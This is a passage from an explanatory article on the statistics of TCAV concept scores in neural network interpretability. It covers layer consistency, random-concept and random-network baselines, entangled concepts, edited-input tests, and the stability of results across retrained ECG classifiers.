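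Saha and colleagues tested three layers. If the neutral score is 0.5 and the layers are independent, a meaningless random concept has a 1/8 chance of scoring above 0.5 in all three. If the layers always agree, the chance is 1/2. If the sensitivities are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of layers, and all the videos share one gradient in each layer, the chance is 1/4. These chances are all high enough that such a result needs no special explanation.

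The ten additional random sets in the study can't show whether the random bar in the charts is high by accident. The random CAVs that failed the significance test separated random clips from other random clips, whereas the bar comes from a CAV that separates random clips from tennis clips. The published results also leave out the still concepts, which were the ones used when the persistent score appeared.

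### How often do conclusions change with the layer?

Saha and colleagues interpret the scores as a shift from general features in early layers to motion in late ones. This assumes that a difference in scores between layers reflects a change in what the network uses. The difference could also arise because the analyst has to learn a new CAV in each layer, and these CAVs may not represent quite the same thing.

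Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs in different layers consistent if a step along the first has the same effect on the network as a step along the second, for every input. A single ReLU between the layers can make this impossible, because it replaces negative activations with zero. Suppose a step along the first CAV lowers an activation by 1 before the ReLU. After the ReLU, an input with the value 3 ends up 1 lower, an input with the value 0.4 ends up 0.4 lower, and an input with the value −2 doesn't change. No fixed step in the next layer reproduces all three effects.

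CAVs from two layers can provably be consistent only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats itself exactly after each step along the CAV. A real network is unlikely to meet this condition. In a test on "striped" in ResNet-50, the CAVs from two layers matched better than random CAVs did, but worse than a vector optimised to match, which didn't match perfectly either.

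The CAVs of one concept may therefore represent different aspects of it in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly activate the CAV for "car". The images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes, and only those for later layers contained recognisable parts of cars.

They then measured how often TCAV scores disagree. For each concept and class, they learned 30 CAVs per layer and noted whether the score was above or below the mean score of random CAVs in that layer. If $p$ is the share of layers above this neutral value, the layer consistency score is

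$$|2(p - 0.5)|$$

The metric is 1 if all layers are on the same side of neutral and 0 if they split evenly. A value of 0.5 means that a quarter of the layers are on the opposite side from the rest. The metric is meant for significant scores, so it measures contradictions between positive and negative influence, not fluctuations around neutral.

| | Artificial pictures of coloured shapes | ImageNet photographs |
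|---|---|---|
| Network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-50 |
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Combinations that split evenly | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Combinations with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The ResNet-50 test covered eight layers, 16 concepts and six classes. The layers agree far more often than they would by chance, since eight independent coin flips would give a mean consistency score of about 0.27. Still, in roughly one case in seven, an analyst who tested a single layer ran a considerable risk of getting the opposite sign from most of the layers.

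In one of the contradictions, the concept "cross" favoured the class "solid red squares" in one layer and counted against it in the next. The CAV classifiers were over 93% accurate in both layers, so the network's activations clearly distinguished crosses from other shapes. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the picture seemed to favour a malignant diagnosis in one layer and a benign one in a later layer, yet the two CAVs' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. Accuracy was therefore no reason to trust one layer over the other.

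*GCAV* (2025) also reports that scores vary widely between the layers of GoogLeNet. In the layer mixed4e, all the tested concepts had uniformly high scores for the class "zebra". This could happen if all the concepts shared a comparison set, because every CAV would then contain the same difference between, say, textures and ordinary photographs. It couldn't happen with relative CAVs learned as differences of means, because the scores of three concepts can then add up to at most 2, an average of two-thirds. *GCAV* proposes combining the layers into one global vector, which makes the scores much steadier but doesn't show which layers were right.

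Aslam and colleagues found more reassuring results. They measured agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. In four kinds of network and five datasets of images and text, agreement with the second-to-last layer was mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers before it. An uninformative layer that scored every concept 0.5 would reach at least 0.5 on this measure, so 0.75 is good but not close to perfect. They learned their CAVs with SignalCAV, which is equivalent to a difference of means when there are two groups.

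Neighbouring late layers thus usually agree, though a minority of concepts change sign somewhere in the network. This agreement weakens the usual interpretation of persistence, because an accidental score will also tend to persist, and the later layers do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

### Checks that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when the analyst changes one part of the experiment and leaves the rest alone.

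| Possible cause of the high late score | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A lucky draw | New random concepts score high and low about equally often |
| A linear output after the layer | All inputs have the same sensitivity, and every run scores 0 or 1 |
| Competition between relative CAVs | The score changes when the analyst replaces another concept but keeps the random clips |
| Movement in the random clips | The score falls when all random clips are still |
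| Courts or people in the random clips | The score falls when the random clips come from other activities and show no people |
| Weak still tennis concepts | Each tennis concept, tested against ordinary still clips, scores like a random concept |

The first step is to draw at least 19 random concepts, the minimum for a rank test at the 0.05 level. Each takes the original random concept's place in the relative comparison, and the tennis clips stay the same. If their scores vary widely around 0.5, the published bar was one draw from a wide distribution. If nearly all the scores are high, luck is ruled out and the cause must be something the random sets share.

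A second series of runs compares random sets with each other, without the tennis clips. It shows how wide the null distribution is in each layer and whether it is centred on the expected 0.5. If it is, and the relative random concepts still score high, their high scores come from the contrast with the tennis clips.

The analyst should also test each CAV's classifier on clips it hasn't seen. When a random concept is compared with three tennis concepts of equal size, a classifier that always answers "tennis" is right 75% of the time, so 75% accuracy doesn't show that a classifier can tell random clips from tennis clips. Averaging the accuracy on random clips and the accuracy on tennis clips corrects for this, because the classifier that always answers "tennis" then gets 50%.

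Kim and colleagues used test sets one-third the size of their training sets. With 30 clips per concept, that ratio leaves only seven or eight for testing, so it is better to rotate which clips are held out until each has been tested once. In each rotation, all clips cut from the same video should be together in either the training set or the test set.

An accuracy near 50% means that the random CAV is an accident of the sample. A high accuracy means that the "random" concept has acquired a theme, roughly "anything but tennis", and that its score describes a real difference, since clips of dinners do differ from clips of tennis. Kim and colleagues found that CAV classifiers for objects became more accurate towards the output, while those for colours were accurate throughout. The network should therefore separate a racket from a dinner plate most easily in the last layers. If a classifier can't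 distinguish still rackets from still plates there, that supports the reading of Saha and colleagues.

The size of the sensitivities is especially useful in layers with a constant gradient, where the TCAV score depends only on their sign. Suppose the sensitivity to "racket" is 1.2, and five random concepts have sensitivities of 0.2, −0.1, 0.15, −0.25 and 0.05. "Racket" and three of the random concepts all score 1, but the sensitivity to "racket" is almost five times the size of the largest random one.

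*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a score of this kind. It averages the sensitivities over all inputs that the network assigns to the class, then compares the averages for concept images and random images with a t-test. The analyst shouldn't rescale the CAVs to length 1 first, because this enlarges accidental differences. A good alternative is to divide each sensitivity by its estimated standard deviation, as Schnoor and colleagues do. Raw sensitivities can't be compared between layers, because activations can be much larger in one layer than in another.

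Finally, the random clips have to match the tennis clips in movement. In the cleanest experiment, the analyst starts with one collection of moving tennis and random clips and makes a still version of each by repeating a single frame. The analyst then runs three comparisons: everything still, everything moving, and still tennis clips with moving random clips. If the random concept scores high only in the third comparison, movement explains the original result. If it also scores high when everything is still, and this holds for most redraws, movement in the random clips can't be the reason.

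A version of the original interpretation could still hold after these checks. If well-matched random concepts still scored around 0.5 or higher in a relative comparison in the last layer, then still crops of players, rackets and balls, taken together, would be no better evidence of tennis for the network than still crops of unrelated things.

This would describe the average of three concepts. Suppose that, measured against the random clips, the sensitivities are 0.9 for the racket, −0.5 for the player and −0.7 for the ball. Their average is −0.1, so the random concept has a sensitivity of 0.1 and scores 1, even though a still racket is strong evidence of tennis in this example. The result also wouldn't extend to static features that the study didn't test, such as the court, or to still objects in their normal surroundings.

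The broader claim that motion matters in late layers rests on the direct comparison of still and moving versions of the same object, in which the last layer favoured the moving version, so it doesn't depend on the random concept.

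## Does beating a random baseline show that the model uses the concept?

A concept that beats its random baseline has a score that arbitrary sets of examples don't usually produce. Researchers tend to report something stronger, such as "the network uses stripes to recognise zebras", which can contain up to four claims.

| Claim | How it can fail | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The score differs from chance | Arbitrary sets often score as high | Random concepts |
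| The direction represents the named concept | Something else accompanies the concept in its examples | Comparison examples that share the accompanying property |
| Changing the concept changes the prediction | The change moves the activations in a different direction from the CAV | Edited inputs |
| The result holds for a retrained network | The result depends on the random starting weights | Several networks trained from scratch |

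Comparing a concept with random concepts directly tests only whether its score differs from chance. Even if the concept beats the random ones, the other three claims remain untested.

### A correlated concept can pass the test

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with another concept if examples of the other concept lie further along the CAV than examples without it. To study this, they trained networks on three versions of their artificial pictures of coloured shapes. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be green or blue. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

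The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity when colour and shape were independent, and had a small positive similarity when only triangles could be red. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

Nicolson and colleagues then scored the concepts for the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on texture and shape. When colour was independent of texture and shape, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too.

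A calculation shows why comparing with random concepts can't reveal this. Suppose a layer has two activations, the share of triangles among the shapes in a picture and the share of red shapes. The class logit rises with the share of triangles and doesn't depend on colour, so its gradient is (1, 0). There are three colours and four shapes, and all permitted combinations are equally common. The concept pictures for "red" contain only red shapes.

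| Version of the dataset | Mean of "red" pictures | Mean of random pictures | "Red" CAV | Sensitivity to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape independent | (0.25, 1) | (0.25, 0.33) | (0, 0.67) | 0 |
| Only triangles can be red | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.11) | (0.67, 0.89) | 0.67 |
| Red and triangle always together | (1, 1) | (0.14, 0.14) | (0.86, 0.86) | 0.86 |

When only triangles can be red, the "red" CAV scores 1 in practically every run, even though the network ignores red. Random concepts score 0.5 on average. The analyst can't detect the problem from the size of the sensitivity either. With 50 pictures per set and four independent shapes per picture, a random concept's sensitivity has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the value for "red" is 14 standard deviations from zero. Adding more random concepts would make the analyst more confident in the false conclusion that red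 matters to the network.

A better comparison set solves the problem here. If the analyst contrasts red triangles with green and blue ones, the CAV becomes (0, 1) and the sensitivity falls to zero. If all triangles in the dataset are red, the analyst can only make this comparison by creating new pictures.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the high score for "red" in their network was misleading. Of their 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network missed none of them. Many of those triangles were presumably green or blue, so the network can detect striped triangles without red. But it could still use red as extra evidence for a triangle without making mistakes, because every red shape in the dataset is a triangle. Testing it on pictures of striped red squares, which it never saw in training, would show whether it does.

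Analysts can also look for entanglement by ranking new pictures along a CAV. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes along a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they relate to ties and suits. A high score for this CAV could reflect clothing. In convolutional networks, analysts can measure the length of the CAV at each position in the picture. For the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAV for "dark corners" was longest in the corners in earlier layers, as expected. The CAV for "dark borders" was longest only at the top, so it probably didn't represent borders elsewhere. Such checks can expose a misleading label, but a CAV that passes them may still be entangled with something the analyst didn't think of.

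### Does changing the concept change the prediction?

Even a CAV with the right label is only a direction in one layer. Suppose an analyst edits an input, for example by adding stripes, and its activations move by $\delta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the class logit and $v$ a CAV of length 1, then for a small edit the logit changes by about

$$g\cdot\delta = (\delta\cdot v)(g\cdot v) + g\cdot\delta_\perp$$

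where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the movement at right angles to the CAV. TCAV measures only $g\cdot v$. The change in the prediction also depends on how far the edit moves the activations along the CAV, and on everything else the edit does to them. Two experiments have compared TCAV with what happens when the input itself changes, and they appear to disagree.

The favourable result comes from the earlier experiment with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The TCAV scores followed each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which served as an approximate ground truth. Saliency maps did much worse. When Kim and colleagues asked 50 people to judge them, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

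The test was easy, though, because the image concept for cabs consisted of pictures of cabs and so was nearly the same as the class. If a network recognises cabs by their appearance at all, a step towards pictures of cabs should raise the cab logit. An analyst can't assume the same when testing "striped" for zebras or a medical feature for a disease.

Pfau and colleagues set a harder task. They used images of lymph node tissue and raised the contrast of all the cancerous ones, so that a network trained on them could learn to use contrast as a sign of cancer. They then changed the contrast of individual test images by 3%, which is almost invisible, and measured how much the network's prediction changed. They ranked the images by this change and compared the ranking with those produced by TCAV sensitivities and by RCAV, their variant that takes a finite step along the CAV.

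They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Its absolute value was 0.85 for RCAV, while TCAV's τ was −0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. These figures come from only one early layer. The table shows the percentage of image pairs that each method ordered correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

| Layer, from early to late | TCAV | RCAV |
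|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 45% | 92% |
| Mixed 5c | 68% | 89% |
| Mixed 6d | 69% | 83% |
| Mixed 7b | 70% | 91% |

In the three later layers, TCAV's share corresponds to a τ of 0.36 to 0.40, which is clearly worse than RCAV. The often-quoted failure, however, applies to the worst of the four layers.

Pfau and colleagues say TCAV fails because it uses a gradient, which approximates the network by a linear function, but their own results make this doubtful. When they shortened RCAV's step from 10 to 0.1, its average effect became 100 times smaller, as it would for a linear function. Measuring the effect of such a small step is close to taking a derivative, yet RCAV still put 81% of the pairs in the right order.

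A likelier cause is that RCAV measures the class probability, as the ground truth does, whereas TCAV uses the logit. With two classes, a small change $d$ in the difference between their logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,d$. If $d$ is 0.1, an image with a probability of 0.5 gains 2.5 percentage points, and one with a probability of 0.98 gains only 0.2. The images that respond most to a change in contrast will therefore often be those with probabilities near 0.5. RCAV scores reflect this pattern regardless of how well they measure sensitivity to contrast. Computing τ for random directions under RCAV would show how much of the 0.85 comes from this effect.

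The caption and contrast results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The caption experiment tested whether the score for a whole class was higher for networks that relied more on the image, while the contrast experiment tested whether individual images were ranked correctly within one network. Suppose five images have sensitivities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a rise in contrast increases their probability of cancer by 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points. All five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 1, which gives the correct direction for the class. But the sensitivities put only five of the ten pairs of images in the right order, so τ is zero.

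The contrast experiment is thus strong evidence against using TCAV sensitivities to explain single images, at least in early layers. It provides little evidence about the class score, which analysts compare with the scores of random concepts. The caption experiment supports the class score, but only for very strong concepts.

RCAV isn't a general solution either. In a second test, Pfau and colleagues gave pictures of clothes new textures and gradually blended one texture into another. RCAV ordered 64% of the pairs correctly and TCAV 53%, and RCAV worked in only two of the layers. Their explanation is that the same change of texture moves the activations of different garments in different directions, so no single CAV can describe it. When an analyst can edit the concept directly, as with contrast, colour or a caption, measuring the edit's effect is the more reliable test.

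### Does the result hold for a retrained network?

Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data end up different. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether TCAV results stay consistent across such networks. The network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 10-second windows cut from 84 day-long heart recordings. On unseen patients, it ranks a window with fibrillation above one without it about 98% of the time.

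They tested irregular timing between heartbeats, ectopic (abnormal) beats, and nearness to a change of rhythm, each at three depths of the network. They made 200 runs for each of the nine combinations of concept and depth. Every run used up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, plus a random CAV learned from randomly labelled windows. They compared the two groups of scores with a permutation test and controlled the false discovery rate across the nine tests.

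Windows with fibrillation have more irregular timing, so a CAV for irregular timing may largely represent fibrillation itself. To address this source of entanglement, Jennah and colleagues relearned every CAV from windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same. At the last depth, irregular timing changed from a negative to a positive influence, and ectopic beats became significant. At the middle depth, nearness to a rhythm change was no longer significant.

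Then they trained four more copies of the network with different starting weights and a different order of training examples, and repeated the controlled analysis on each. The table shows how many of the five networks gave each result.

| Concept | Depth | Significantly positive | Significantly negative | Not significant | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
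| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Last | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversal |
| Ectopic beats | Last | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Nearness to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversal |
| Nearness to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicates |
| Nearness to rhythm change | Last | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |

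By the published count, three combinations replicated, two were inconclusive and four showed signs of an unstable direction. The rule for "replicates" requires a significant result in all five networks, however, and nearness to a rhythm change at the middle depth was significant in only four. Strictly, two combinations replicated and three were inconclusive. The rule for a reversal is much easier to meet, because one significant result that contradicts the original network is enough. But all four reversals remain if the rule demands two such results, and two remain if it demands three. (Jennah and colleagues write that only one would remain, which doesn't match their results for the individual networks.)

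Comparing the results with the random baseline did almost nothing to reveal this. Of the 45 results, 39 differed significantly from the random CAVs, including results with opposite signs for the same concept and depth. At the last depth, nearness to a rhythm change was highly significant in the original network with and without the control for fibrillation, but two of the copies gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

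This can happen because a coherent concept has a stable CAV. Within one network, the concept's score is consistently above or below neutral, and 200 runs are enough to distinguish it from the random average. Whether the score is above or below neutral may depend on the network's starting weights.

If the starting weights decided the side like a coin toss, all five networks would agree one time in 16, which would give about 0.6 unanimous results among the nine combinations. There were three, counting non-significant results by their sign too. The other six combinations split three to two or four to one, much as coin tosses would. The agreement is probably more than luck, although results for the same concept at different depths aren't independent.

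With only five networks, a single combination can reach a p-value of 0.05 in such a coin-toss test only if the analyst predicted its direction, which halves the smallest possible p-value to 1/32. For irregular timing, a positive influence is an obvious prediction because irregular timing defines the disease. The influence is positive in all five networks at the early depth, but significantly negative in two of them at the middle depth.

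A reversal doesn't prove that the result for the original network was wrong, because two copies might really use a concept differently. A hospital that runs only one copy needs to know how that copy uses it. But the reversals could also come from the method, for instance if the CAVs also reflect other features, which differ between copies. To find out, researchers could shift the heartbeats in a recording to make their timing more irregular, and check whether each copy's output moves in the direction its score predicts.

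The study covers one architecture and one dataset, and all five networks used the same split of patients into training and test sets. It shows that directions can reverse after retraining, but not how often this happens in general.

### Untrained and randomised networks

A random-concept baseline tests the trained network with random examples in place of the concept's examples. A complementary baseline uses the concept's examples but replaces the trained network with an untrained one that has the same design and random weights. If the untrained network gives a similar result, training can't be the reason for it.

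*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from a random network. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The correction removes that kind of error. The harder cases are results that are far better than guessing but no better than those from a random network.

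The test works like the earlier rank test, with random networks in place of random concepts. In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies it to BERT, a language model. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 random versions of BERT. The classifiers on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random networks. The trained network's advantage over the random ones grew towards the later layers.

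This result probably occurs because a random network still gives each word its own vector, so a linear classifier can learn that certain words are common in negative reviews. The information comes from the text, and the network only has to preserve it. In a second experiment, the classifiers identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random network.

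Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. They find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Automatic ratings of such features don't reveal whether the transformer was trained, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates. A feature that responds to one clear topic may therefore reflect the text the network received rather than anything it learned.

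In TCAV, a coherent concept can have a consistent effect even in an untrained network with random weights, so it can beat random concepts there too. Only comparing the trained network with an untrained one can show that the score doesn't depend on training.

But the TCAV score is a poor statistic for this comparison. Initial weights are usually distributed symmetrically about zero. Flipping the sign of every output-layer weight therefore gives an equally likely random network in which every gradient points the opposite way, so a score of $t$ becomes $1-t$. If only a linear output follows the layer, every score is 0 or 1, and half of the random networks will match a trained network's score of 1. The p-value then can't fall much below 0.5, however strongly the trained network responds to the concept.

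The analyst can avoid this by using the size of the sensitivity. Training changes the scale of the weights, so raw sizes aren't comparable between networks. To correct for this, the analyst can divide the concept's average sensitivity by the standard deviation of the average sensitivities to random concepts in the same network. The analyst can then compare the trained network's ratio with the ratios from the random networks, which serve as the null distribution.

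An analyst can also randomise only part of the network or its training.

| What the analyst randomises | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and examples | Whether the result needs any training |
| Only the layers after the one under study | The CAV and its classifier's accuracy | Whether the later layers learned to respond to the concept |
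| The labels during training | Architecture and training images | Whether the result needs a real link between images and classes |

Randomising only the later layers suits TCAV particularly well because a CAV depends only on the layers up to the one under study. The CAV stays the same, so any change in the result must come from the gradients. Randomising the whole network changes both the CAV and the gradients. Rahman and colleagues randomised the labels instead, training their melanoma classifier on shuffled ones.

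Most of these comparisons take little compute, because random weights require no training. Comparisons with shuffled labels take more if the network has to be trained on them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test a low bar. A trained network may represent a concept better than any random one without using it for the prediction. Failing the test is inconclusive too. The layers of BERT that didn't beat the random networks still contained information about parts of speech, much of which was already available in the word vectors. A linear classifier can probably detect redness in the activations of almost any image network, trained or not, but a trained network may still rely on redness to recognise fire engines.
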